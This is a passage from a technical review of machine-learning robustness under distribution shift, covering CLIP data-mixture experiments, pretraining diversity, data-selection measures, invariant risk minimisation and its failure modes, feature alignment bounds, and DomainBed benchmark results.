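Nguyen and colleagues replaced half of a 15-million-pair LAION training set with Flickr data. The mixture's trend line lay between those of the two sources and moved smoothly from one to the other as they changed the proportions. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the 15-million mixture, so the smaller amount of data from each source cannot explain the result. A model trained on 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources was less robust on each shift than a model trained on the best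 single source for that shift.

They also found that averaging the outputs of models trained separately on each source gave the same trend line as training one model on the combined data. A developer who already has a model for each source can therefore predict the effects of many mixtures without training on any of them.

#### Why the mixture falls in between

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes. An example $x$ from a source equals $y\theta$ plus random noise, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the vector $\theta$ is the direction in which the classes differ in that source. A linear classifier trained on enough data learns roughly this direction. Test set $j$ has its own direction $\theta_j$, and $\rho_j$ is larger when the test set's signal is stronger relative to its noise. Applying the inverse of the normal distribution function, a standard transformation,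 to accuracy on test set $j$ gives a value proportional to $\cos(\theta_j,\theta)\,\rho_j$.

The constant of proportionality depends on the amount of training data but is the same for both test sets. It therefore cancels when one divides the transformed accuracy on the shifted test set (2) by that on the ordinary one (1):

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

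This explains why adding more data from the same source moves a model along its trend line without changing the line. A steeper line means higher accuracy under shift for the same ordinary accuracy.

Pooling two sources gives a direction $\bar\theta$ that is the average of their directions, weighted by source size. Suppose the ordinary test direction is $(1,0)$, the shifted one is $(0.6,0.8)$ and $\rho_1=\rho_2$. A source with direction $(1,0)$ has a slope of 0.60, and one with direction $(0.96,0.28)$ has a slope of 0.83. An equal mixture has direction $(0.98,0.14)$ and a slope of 0.71. In general, pooling averages both the numerator and the denominator of the slope, up to a common factor, so the mixture's slope must lie between those of the two sources.

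But a mixture can have an intermediate slope and still be more accurate than either source alone. Let the ordinary test direction be $(1,0,0)$ and the shifted one $(0.8,0,0.6)$, with $\rho_1=\rho_2=1$ and unlimited training data. Sources with directions $(1,0.5,0)$ and $(1,-0.5,0)$ have opposite errors in the second coordinate. A model trained on either one is 81.4% accurate on the ordinary test set and 76.3% accurate on the shifted one. In an equal mixture the errors cancel, and the accuracies rise to 84.1% and 78.8%. All three slopes are 0.8, so effective robustness does not measure this benefit of pooling.

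Dilution is also less of a problem for a developer who does not know which shift to expect. The best source for sketches was not the best for ObjectNet, so a developer who trains on only one source may choose the wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and giving more weight to the better ones, which is sensible if the test sets represent the intended use.

These results seem to conflict with the robot experiments, where spreading the same number of demonstrations over more rooms helped a great deal. The likely explanation is that a single room contains little variety, whereas Reddit alone contains photographs by a very large number of people. Adding Wikipedia as a second source may not add much variety that matters for the test.

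Nguyen and colleagues also use their simple model to explain why filtering can help. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to discard image-text pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, if the CLIP model used for filtering is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, training on the filtered data gives a slope between those of the two CLIP models. It is unknown whether this condition holds for LAION.

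The experiments used at most 30 million pairs, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger scales because effective robustness hardly depends on the size of the training set. Repeating the experiments at OpenAI's scale would have been very expensive, since training one of its CLIP models took 18 days on 592 GPUs.

### Had CLIP already seen the test domain?

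CLIP's high accuracy on sketches would be less impressive if its training data contained many sketches. An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But this filtering could leave other drawings in the training data, and a drawing of a violin can teach a model how drawings look even if the test set contains only drawings of dogs.

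Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole domain. They called an image a rendition if it had flat or simplified textures, like most sketches, paintings and graphics, and natural if it kept the fine textures of a photograph. After labelling 19,000 images from LAION by hand, they trained classifiers to sort a version of LAION with 200 million images. They kept only the images classified with confidence, which were 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

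They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

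Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. The total number of images stayed the same, so quantity cannot explain the gain. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the random sample, because that sample also contains many images that the classifiers could not confidently classify.

The model trained only on natural images was still far better than chance on renditions, so some of what it learned carried over. Its 17.8% accuracy may be an overestimate, because the classifiers' precision was about 98%, so roughly 2% of the "natural" images, more than a million, may not be natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models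 trained on random LAION samples of the same size. The ratio barely changed with scale, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not close the gap, although they did not test training sets of billions of images.

These findings narrow the conclusion of Fang and colleagues. The training distribution explains much of CLIP's robustness, but CLIP is robust to sketches and paintings largely because its training data includes them. On the other shifts, such as ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as one trained on all kinds of LAION images, so web photographs seem to be enough to prepare a model for unusual photographs. The results also support Yu, Zhang and colleagues' objection to benchmarks that start from pretrained weights.

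Natural images and renditions also complemented each other. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best proportions are unclear because the paper's main text recommends between one and three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

### Diversity of pretraining data after fine-tuning

The CLIP experiments tested models straight after pretraining, but many developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a specific task before using it. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied the robustness of fine-tuned models in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, using iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They pretrained networks on various sets of images, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 photographs of 182 species,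 and tested them on photographs from other cameras. They scored the models with macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and measured effective robustness relative to performance on the original cameras.

The number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images was no better than training from scratch, but 25,000 images made a clear difference, and larger sets helped more. Finer labels also helped somewhat. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and merging them into 17 reduced it further.

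Several kinds of diversity made almost no difference when the number of images stayed fixed:

- With 60,000 images, using four times as many categories worked as well as using four times as many images per category. The same was true with 300,000 images.
- Within broad categories such as "dog", drawing images from 12 subcategories was no better than drawing them from 4.
- Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though the task was to recognise animals.
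- ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi, were about equally useful.

Some variety was still necessary. Ramanujan and colleagues expect that pretraining on one image repeated many times would not work, and computer-generated fractal patterns helped much less than photographs. They suggest that the benefit of diversity levels off once the data are diverse enough. ImageNet's photographs may reach that point with only a few subcategories, as Reddit alone may for CLIP.

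Ramanujan and colleagues find that the quantity of data matters, while Fang and colleagues claim that it does not, but the two results concern different stages of training. Fang and colleagues train models on larger and smaller samples of the same data and test them directly. Ramanujan and colleagues vary the amount of pretraining, then always fine-tune on the same wildlife photographs. A network with very little pretraining is almost the same as one trained from scratch, so as pretraining increases, its trend line has to move from the from-scratch line towards the pretrained one.

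Fine-tuning may also hide differences between sources. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on Flickr data, LAION and OpenAI's 400 million images all fell on the same trend line as models pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning has also reduced robustness elsewhere, as in Lin and Heckel's MRI networks, so a diverse pretraining mix may matter less to someone who plans to fine-tune. But most of this evidence comes from one kind of shift, between wildlife cameras. The effect of pretraining depends on the task, since on fMoW, a satellite image dataset, fine-tuned pretrained models fall on the same trend line as models trained from scratch.

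### Diverse examples from a single source

More recently, researchers working on language models have studied diversity among individual examples, which can vary widely even within a single source, such as a textbook with 500 kinds of problem.

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) kept the source fixed by using one large language model to write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, starting from examples in two existing datasets. They did the same for the language task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. They then drew 300 training sets of varying diversity from these pools, trained a small model on each, and tested it on seven benchmarks for its task that differed from the two starting datasets.

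Their measure of diversity, G-Vendi, is based on what each example would teach a model. A small language model computes the gradient for each example, which is the direction in which training on that example would change the model's weights. Two problems with different wording but the same solution method should have similar gradients. The measure scales the gradients to equal length and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their similarity matrix, which show how much of the variation lies in each direction. The score is

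$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all gradients are identical and $k$ if they fall into $k$ equal-sized groups at right angles to one another. So it estimates how many distinct things a model learns from the examples.

Among training sets of equal size, those with higher diversity scores led to better results on the unfamiliar benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for both mathematics and the language task. An ordinary diversity measure, based on differences in the meaning of the text, reached 0.75 for mathematics and 0.84 for the language task. Training sets with 10,000 diverse problems often beat sets with 100,000 less diverse ones. On new problems of the same kind as those used to create the pool, quantity mattered more.

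Jung and colleagues also created two sets of problems. One started from 10,000 example problems and used 100 fictional characters to vary the setting. The other started from 100 example problems and used 10,000 characters. For samples of 10,000 problems, the table gives performance as a percentage of that of a reference model trained on the full pool.

| Training set | Performance on unfamiliar benchmarks | G-Vendi | Diversity of meaning |
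|---|---|---|---|
| Many example problems, few characters | 54.8% | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Few example problems, many characters | 38.2% | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The worse training set scored as more diverse on the measure based on meaning. Rafferty and Rajan's dataset classifier has a similar weakness as a test of diversity. However, the comparison between the two sets of problems slightly favours the first, which also drew on a hundred times as many existing problems, so its advantage may partly reflect better raw material.

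The study provides little evidence about whether to add a second source, because all problems for a task came from the same generator and the benchmarks, although different, tested the same general skill. A team could use such a measure to check whether a proposed source would teach a model anything new, but a high score would not reveal wrong or conflicting labels. Jung and colleagues controlled for quality by producing all their data the same way, which a team collecting data from many places usually cannot do.

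### Choosing proportions for text sources

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski et al., 2026) compares sources of text, starting with a 17-part version of the Pile, a popular collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia. A language model trained only on the largest part did better than one trained with ADO, a leading method for adjusting the proportions of all the parts during training.

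The largest part, PileCC, consists of pages from across the web. It is only one of the Pile's 17 parts, but it contains a huge number of sources if each website counts as one. The result shows that a broad web collection can be more useful than a mixture that includes narrower ones, but it does not show that training on a single website would work.

Su and colleagues propose to choose proportions using epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model can learn from data. They estimate it from the loss during training:

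$$\sum_{i}\big(\text{loss on text } i \text{ when first seen}-\text{loss of the final model on text } i\big).$$

Text that the model keeps getting better at predicting adds the most epiplexity. Repetitive text adds little because the model learns it almost immediately, and random characters add none because the model never learns to predict them. Su and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile and found that parts with higher epiplexity also tended to give better results on other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points it is suggestive at best.

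Their selection method, EpiSelect, repeatedly predicts which sources would add most to this sum and samples more text from them. They tested it on the Common Pile, which has 30 sources, and gave every method the same total amount of training text. The tasks included science questions and common-sense reasoning.

| Method | Average accuracy, 124 million parameters | Average accuracy, 1.3 billion parameters |
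|---|---|---|
| Proportions based on source size | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

Better proportions helped by only about one percentage point, and the models were small by current standards. Su and colleagues call the tasks out-of-distribution because the models were not trained for them. This is a looser test than holding out a source, because some of the 30 sources may well contain similar questions.

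The method also estimates how much sources help one another. It predicts the loss on source $m$ from the amount of text $n_k$ seen from every source $k$:

$$\hat L_m=\epsilon_m+\beta_m\Big(\sum_k \gamma_{m,k}\,n_k\Big)^{-\alpha_m}.$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, while $\beta_m$ and $\alpha_m$ describe how the loss falls. The weight $\gamma_{m,k}$ measures how useful text from source $k$ is for predicting source $m$. For example, if $\gamma_{m,m}$ were 0.9 and $\gamma_{m,k}$ were 0.05, 18 words from source $k$ would be as useful for predicting source $m$ as one word from source $m$ itself.

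By the end of training, most sources had a large weight for themselves and a small one for nearly all others. The few strong links were often one-sided, so training on one source improved predictions on another much more than the reverse. This resembles the finding that photographs were a poor substitute for sketches in CLIP's training data. But the formula allows only positive weights, so these estimates could not show whether training on one source made the model worse at predicting another.

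## Can training methods find features that hold in every source?

Pooled training ignores which source each example came from. A method that uses source labels can drop features that predict the diagnosis differently at different hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers often discard source information on purpose. The creators of MNIST, for example, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling hid which features stay the same from one writer to the next.

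Several training methods use source labels but differ in what they try to make equal across sources. This choice matters a lot even in a very small example.

### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues describe three variables, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,s),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,s),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

$N(0,s)$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance $s$. For instance, $Y$ might be the amount of fluid in a patient's lungs, $X_1$ the severity of the heart problem that causes it, and $X_2$ the dose of a drug that doctors give to remove the fluid. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ at hospitals with different values of $s$.

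The slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ is 1 at every hospital. The slope of $Y$ on $X_2$ is their covariance divided by the variance of $X_2$, or $2s/(2s+1)$. This is 0.67 at $s=1$ and 0.89 at $s=4$, so one can see by comparing two such hospitals that the drug dose is an unreliable predictor. If both hospitals had the same $s$, the slopes would match and no amount of data from them would expose the problem, as with the breathing tubes at hospitals A and B.

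Pooled training relies on $X_2$ because doing so reduces the error at every training hospital. With equal numbers of patients from a hospital with $s=1$ and one with $s=4$, it gives the rule $0.29X_1+0.71X_2$. This rule has a mean squared error of 0.59 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second, compared with 1 and 4 for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone. But if doctors at a new hospital with $s=1$ choose doses less consistently, so that the noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 10, the pooled rule's error rises to 5.2, while the error from using $X_1$ alone is still 1.

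### What each method makes equal

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features $\Phi(x)$ for which the same predictor $w$ is the best possible one in every source:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every source } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in source $e$. This is hard to solve, because checking a single candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best predictor in each source. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output $f$ by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if changing $w$ slightly would reduce the loss in any source:

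$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The pooled rule incurs this penalty. Shrinking all its predictions by 15% would lower the error at the hospital with $s=1$, and enlarging them by 5% would lower it at the hospital with $s=4$. For a general rule $aX_1+bX_2$, the penalty is zero only if

$$s\left[(a+2b)-(a+b)^2-b^2\right]=b^2$$

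at both hospitals. The left side is proportional to $s$ and the right side does not depend on it, so both must be zero. That requires $b=0$, and $a$ must then be 0 or 1. Since $a=0$ predicts zero for everyone and has a higher loss, IRM chooses $X_1$. If the two hospitals had the same $s$, there would be only one equation, and many rules that use $X_2$ would satisfy it.

Risk extrapolation tries to equalise the loss across training sources. One version, called V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), adds the variance of the sources' losses to the training objective. The reasoning is that if the loss differs between two training sources, it may differ even more at a new one. Another version extrapolates the difference explicitly. If the losses at two sources are 0.1 and 0.3, it adds the difference of 0.2 to the higher loss and minimises the result, 0.5.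 Either version may make the model worse on the easier source.

Feature alignment makes the distribution of the features the same in every source. One method, CORAL, penalises differences between sources in the features' means and covariances. Another, adversarial training, trains a second network to identify the source from the features, while the main network learns features that make this harder.

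Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the highest loss among the training sources, without requiring anything to be equal across them. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, its solution also solves pooled training with some weighting of the sources. In the linear example, no such weighting removes $X_2$.

The table shows what each method finds if it has unlimited data from the hospitals with $s=1$ and $s=4$, uses only linear rules and features, and applies any penalty at full strength.

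| Method | Made equal across sources | Resulting rule | Error at $s=1$ | Error at $s=4$ | Error at $s=1$ with noisier $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Nothing | $0.29X_1+0.71X_2$ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| GroupDRO | Nothing | $0.20X_1+0.80X_2$ | 0.68 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| IRM | Best predictor given the features | $X_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk extrapolation | Loss | $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 10 |
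| Feature alignment | Distribution of the features | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

GroupDRO relies on the drug dose even more than pooled training does, because its loss is highest at $s=4$, where the dose is most useful. Risk extrapolation rejects the right rule because $X_1$ predicts $Y$ less accurately at $s=4$ than at $s=1$. The paper that proposed risk extrapolation acknowledges that IRM has an advantage when some sources are inherently noisier. If the two hospitals had differed in the noise of $X_2$ instead, risk extrapolation would also have chosen $X_1$. Feature alignment finds no usable feature, because every weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a larger variance at $s=4$.

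IRM's success here is unsurprising, since the example comes from the paper that introduced it. Because IRM ignores $X_2$, it is less accurate than the pooled rule at every new hospital with $s$ above 0.56, as long as the noise in $X_2$ does not change. If the sources differ only in $P(x)$, the relation between the full input and the label is the same in every source, so IRM has no features to remove. Risk extrapolation may still help in that case by giving rare kinds of input more weight when training a model with limited capacity.

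### How many sources does IRM need?

The linear example has one unreliable feature and two hospitals. With more unreliable features, a combination of them can look reliable even if none does on its own.

Suppose the score for a text marker on an X-ray averages +2 for patients with pneumonia and −2 for other patients at hospital A, but is unrelated to pneumonia at hospital B. The score for a breathing tube is unrelated to pneumonia at A but has those same averages at B. Comparing the hospitals would show that each score's relation to pneumonia differs between them, but the sum of the two scores has the same relation to pneumonia at both. Suppose also that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, that half of the patients have pneumonia, and that a diagnosis based on the lungs alone is right for 84% of patients.

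| Features used | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy where marker and tube are unrelated to pneumonia | Accuracy where the marker's relation is reversed and the tube is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Marker plus tube | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| Lungs and marker plus tube | 96% | 72% | 28% |

All three rules satisfy IRM's condition at A and B, and IRM would choose the last because it has the lowest training loss. Wang, Bai and colleagues call the sum of the scores a spurious invariant feature. Adding a third training hospital with a different pattern would usually reveal that the feature is spurious.

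In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the label shifts the average of every feature, by the same amount in every source for invariant features and by varying amounts for the others. Let $d_e$ be the number of non-invariant features. They prove that if the observed inputs are a linear function of all the features and there are more than $d_e$ sources, IRM's best solution uses only invariant features, apart from rare coincidences. With $d_e$ sources or fewer, a solution that uses non-invariant features can typically meet IRM's condition and have a lower training loss. A radiograph probably contains far more non-invariant features than any dataset has hospitals, so the second case is the more likely one for radiograph datasets.

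Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires $d-r+d/r$ suitably varied sources for $d$ inputs and $r$ learned features, which is 12 sources for 20 inputs and 10 features, but thousands for an image with thousands of pixels. In their simulations, however, three sources were enough for 10 causes and 10 effects of the label. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than pooled training in all eight set-ups, mostly by orders of magnitude. The algebra of the linear example suggests why so few sources can be enough. With several effects, each with its own constant noise, $b^2$ becomes the sum of their squared weights, and this sum must still be zero if $s$ takes two different values.

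Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove that almost any two sources are enough for the original form of IRM in some families of sources. The proof requires finitely many possible inputs and labels, with probabilities that are analytic (particularly smooth) functions of the sources' parameters. The inputs can then be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a grouping is unlikely to match by accident in two sources. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, by contrast, features can be mixed in any proportion, and some mixture will match. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many sources from one part of the range may not reveal what happens in the rest. The number of sources needed therefore depends heavily on how sources vary, which a team with a few hospitals rarely knows.

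These results are hard to compare with the count by Dwork and colleagues, which covers only new hospitals from the same population. IRM is meant to work even at hospitals unlike any in the training data, as long as the invariant features still relate to the label in the same way.

#### Attempts to manage with fewer sources

Salaudeen and Koyejo say that some variants of IRM need fewer sources because they impose stricter conditions. IRM requires only that the average label for given features be the same in every source, while stricter variants also compare properties such as the label's variance. But Rosenfeld and colleagues say that their results extend to the alternatives that had been proposed when they wrote, including risk extrapolation. The marker and tube example shows how this can happen, since the whole distribution of the label given the sum of the marker and tube is the same at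 A and B, and so is the loss. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) adjusted the V-REx penalty in *Risk Variance Penalization* because they found that it lacked theoretical support, but equal losses at A and B would satisfy their version too.

Salaudeen and Koyejo address a different gap in IRM, which is that a model can satisfy its condition while using only some of the causes of the label. Their method learns two sets of features. The first must have the same best predictor in every source, while the second may have a different one in each. Together, the two sets must predict the label as well as the full input does, and they must be statistically independent among examples with the same label. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that, under their assumptions about causes and effects, the first set then contains all the causes of the label and nothing else. But the proof also assumes that features containing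 an effect of the label cannot have the same best predictor in every training source. The marker and tube example suggests that this assumption, too, requires enough sources.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, instead reweight the training examples. They divide the loss on each example by the estimated probability of its invariant features given its spurious ones, so a cow on sand counts for more than a cow on grass. The reweighting can be added to other methods, but it depends on estimating which features are spurious, which is much of the original problem.

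#### Non-linear features

Even with more sources, a neural network may not learn to rely only on invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear model that uses only invariant features for inputs close to those of a training hospital and all features elsewhere. If there are 1,000 non-invariant features, each "close" region can be small enough to exclude distant hospitals and still contain all but about $3\times10^{-14}$ of the training data. The IRM penalty is then close to zero, and no realistic amount of training data would distinguish this model from one that uses invariant features everywhere. But at a hospital far enough from all the training hospitals, it makes nearly the same predictions as a pooled model, and almost all of them are wrong if the misleading correlations are strong and reversed there.

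Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works in this setting only if the training sources roughly cover the possibilities, in which case pooled training or GroupDRO should do about as well. Their construction proves that a bad model can satisfy the objective, but not that ordinary training would find one. A network might well learn something simpler that carries over better.

### What the practical penalty misses

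IRMv1 can fail even when the original form of IRM would succeed. Kamath and colleagues show this with two yes-or-no features, which could stand for lungs and a breathing tube. The lung feature matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at every hospital. The tube feature matches it for 80% at one training hospital, 75% at the other and 10% at the test hospital. The table gives half the mean squared error, with diagnoses coded as 1 and −1.

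| Method | First training hospital | Second training hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical penalty at full strength | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The original form requires all patients who receive a given prediction to have the same average diagnosis at every hospital. The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. The rule it accepts predicts 0.96 when lungs and tube both indicate disease, although the true averages at the training hospitals are 0.95 and 0.93. It predicts 0.29 when only the lungs indicate disease, although the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the errors cancel.

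They cancel at every hospital of this kind, no matter how often the tube matches the diagnosis. Adding hospitals therefore helps only if it lowers the tube's average match rate to about 71% or less, the range in which the lung-based rule has the lowest training loss.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of this problem, IRMv1 and pooled training did about equally badly, although the exact solution had suggested that IRMv1 would do worse. On Arjovsky and colleagues' image task, IRMv1 was clearly better than pooled training, but choosing among the trained networks without test data would have led to a poor one.

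Random variation in the data can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three sources for which the practical form of IRM finds the right rule, then changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. With the penalty at full strength, the only remaining solution predicted zero for everyone. A weaker penalty avoids this, but there is no established way to choose its strength without data from the test source.

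Even with a correct list of invariant features, a training method may choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant features, where the model can rely on either but not both. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. IRM chooses the other, which has a slightly lower loss in all the training sources but a loss of up to 0.50 elsewhere.

### Why alignment fails when disease rates differ

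A more basic limitation of feature alignment is that if the features have the same distribution at two hospitals, any classifier that uses them must diagnose the disease equally often at both. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of radiographs at Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. The classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must therefore add up to at least 33 percentage points. Diagnosing nobody with pneumonia gives a total of 35.4 points, so a classifier with perfectly aligned features could improve on that by at most 2.4 points.

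Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 .$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the two domains, $Y$ stands for the labels, $Z$ stands for the features, and $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. It is only about 8 points for perfectly aligned features at the NIH and Mount Sinai, but it shows that the unavoidable error shrinks as the features are allowed to differ.

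Alignment can fail even when the disease rates are equal. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the inputs in one domain lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. In the other domain, they lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly. But shifting both sets of inputs to the range from 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly and gives every point opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier then mislabels each point in exactly one domain. Alignment has reduced the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

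A team with labels from both domains would notice this problem during training, because the loss would be high. The problem is more dangerous in domain adaptation, where the new hospital supplies images without labels. Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial alignment on pairs of digit datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the unlabelled dataset rose for fewer than ten training steps and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the labelled dataset kept rising. Forced alignment can also be unnecessary. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples with partly overlapping domains where ordinary training on the labelled source does better.

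One remedy is to align the features separately within each class, so that patients with pneumonia have similar features at both hospitals, and so do patients without it. The overall feature distributions can then differ with the disease rate, which removes the forced error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) starts from Zhao and colleagues' bound and takes this approach. Matching within classes is straightforward with labelled data from every training hospital, but the features may still differ at a new hospital.

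### Where the errors arise

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured which of these problems occur in trained networks. They divided the error at an unseen hospital into four parts:

- the error at the training hospitals;
- the further error that remains if one keeps the network's features but fits a new linear classifier to labelled data from the unseen hospital;
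- the further error if a single classifier has to serve the training hospitals and the unseen one;
- the further error of the classifier that the network actually learned.

The features are inadequate at the new hospital if the second part is large, whereas a large fourth part means that the features could be good enough but training chose the wrong classifier.

One study used Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, to train networks to detect tumours. Three hospitals supplied the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. Tumours are equally common at all five, so aligning features across hospitals does not force any errors here. Poor features were still the main cause of error at the unseen hospitals for the networks that performed well. As training continued, the features became more alike across hospitals, even under pooled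 training, and often became less useful at the unseen ones. Across trained networks, how closely the features matched was not correlated with error.

On artificially coloured digits, most methods aligned the features across the training domains but not the unseen ones, and their error was usually above 80%. One method, which penalises statistical dependence between features and source, aligned all the domains at the right penalty strength and reduced the error to 9%. Alignment can therefore work very well if it carries over to new domains and the label rates are equal.

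For the tissue images, Galstyan and colleagues then tried keeping the features fixed. They took a network already trained without labels on ImageNet photographs and trained only a linear classifier on top of it.

| Training method | Features | Error at the validation hospital | Error at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Learned from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Pooled training | Fixed | 13.8% | 7.7% |
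| Pooled training without weight decay | Fixed | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| GroupDRO | Fixed | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM | Fixed | 14.7% | 8.1% |

With fixed features, neither GroupDRO nor IRM improved on pooled training. A linear classifier fitted with labels from the test hospital still had a 6.2% error rate there, so a better classifier could have improved little on pooled training.

Galstyan and colleagues suggest keeping rich features and focusing on the classifier, rather than making the features invariant. The large drop in error in their experiment overstates the support for this, because the fixed features came from a different type of network that was also trained on many more images. Pretraining could explain most of the improvement. The experiment also had only two unseen hospitals, and a network's accuracy at one barely predicted its accuracy at the other.

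## What do domain generalisation benchmarks show?

Galstyan and colleagues tested invariance methods on one collection of tissue images and on artificially coloured digits. Benchmarks compare many methods on many datasets under the same rules, so a method can't look better than its rivals merely because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

### How a leave-one-domain-out test runs

PACS is the most widely used dataset for these tests. It has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of the domains and measure its accuracy on the fourth. They repeat this with each domain as the test domain and average the four results.

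A method's accuracy also depends on its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fixed a procedure for choosing them in DomainBed, their benchmark software. For each method and hidden domain, DomainBed trains 20 models with random hyperparameters on 80% of the images from each training domain, then keeps one. It repeats this three times with new random choices to show how much of a method's lead could be luck. The first set of experiments required training 45,900 networks.

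Pooled training averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, ranging from 78.0% on cartoons to 97.8% on photographs. The best previously published result for a specialised method was 84.5%.

### DomainBed's results

DomainBed covers seven datasets: PACS, Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by six angles), VLCS (photographs from four collections), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from four camera locations) and DomainNet (345 kinds of object in six styles). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight other methods. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of these nine methods, under three ways of choosing among the 20 models. MMD is a feature alignment method like CORAL.

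| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out a training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
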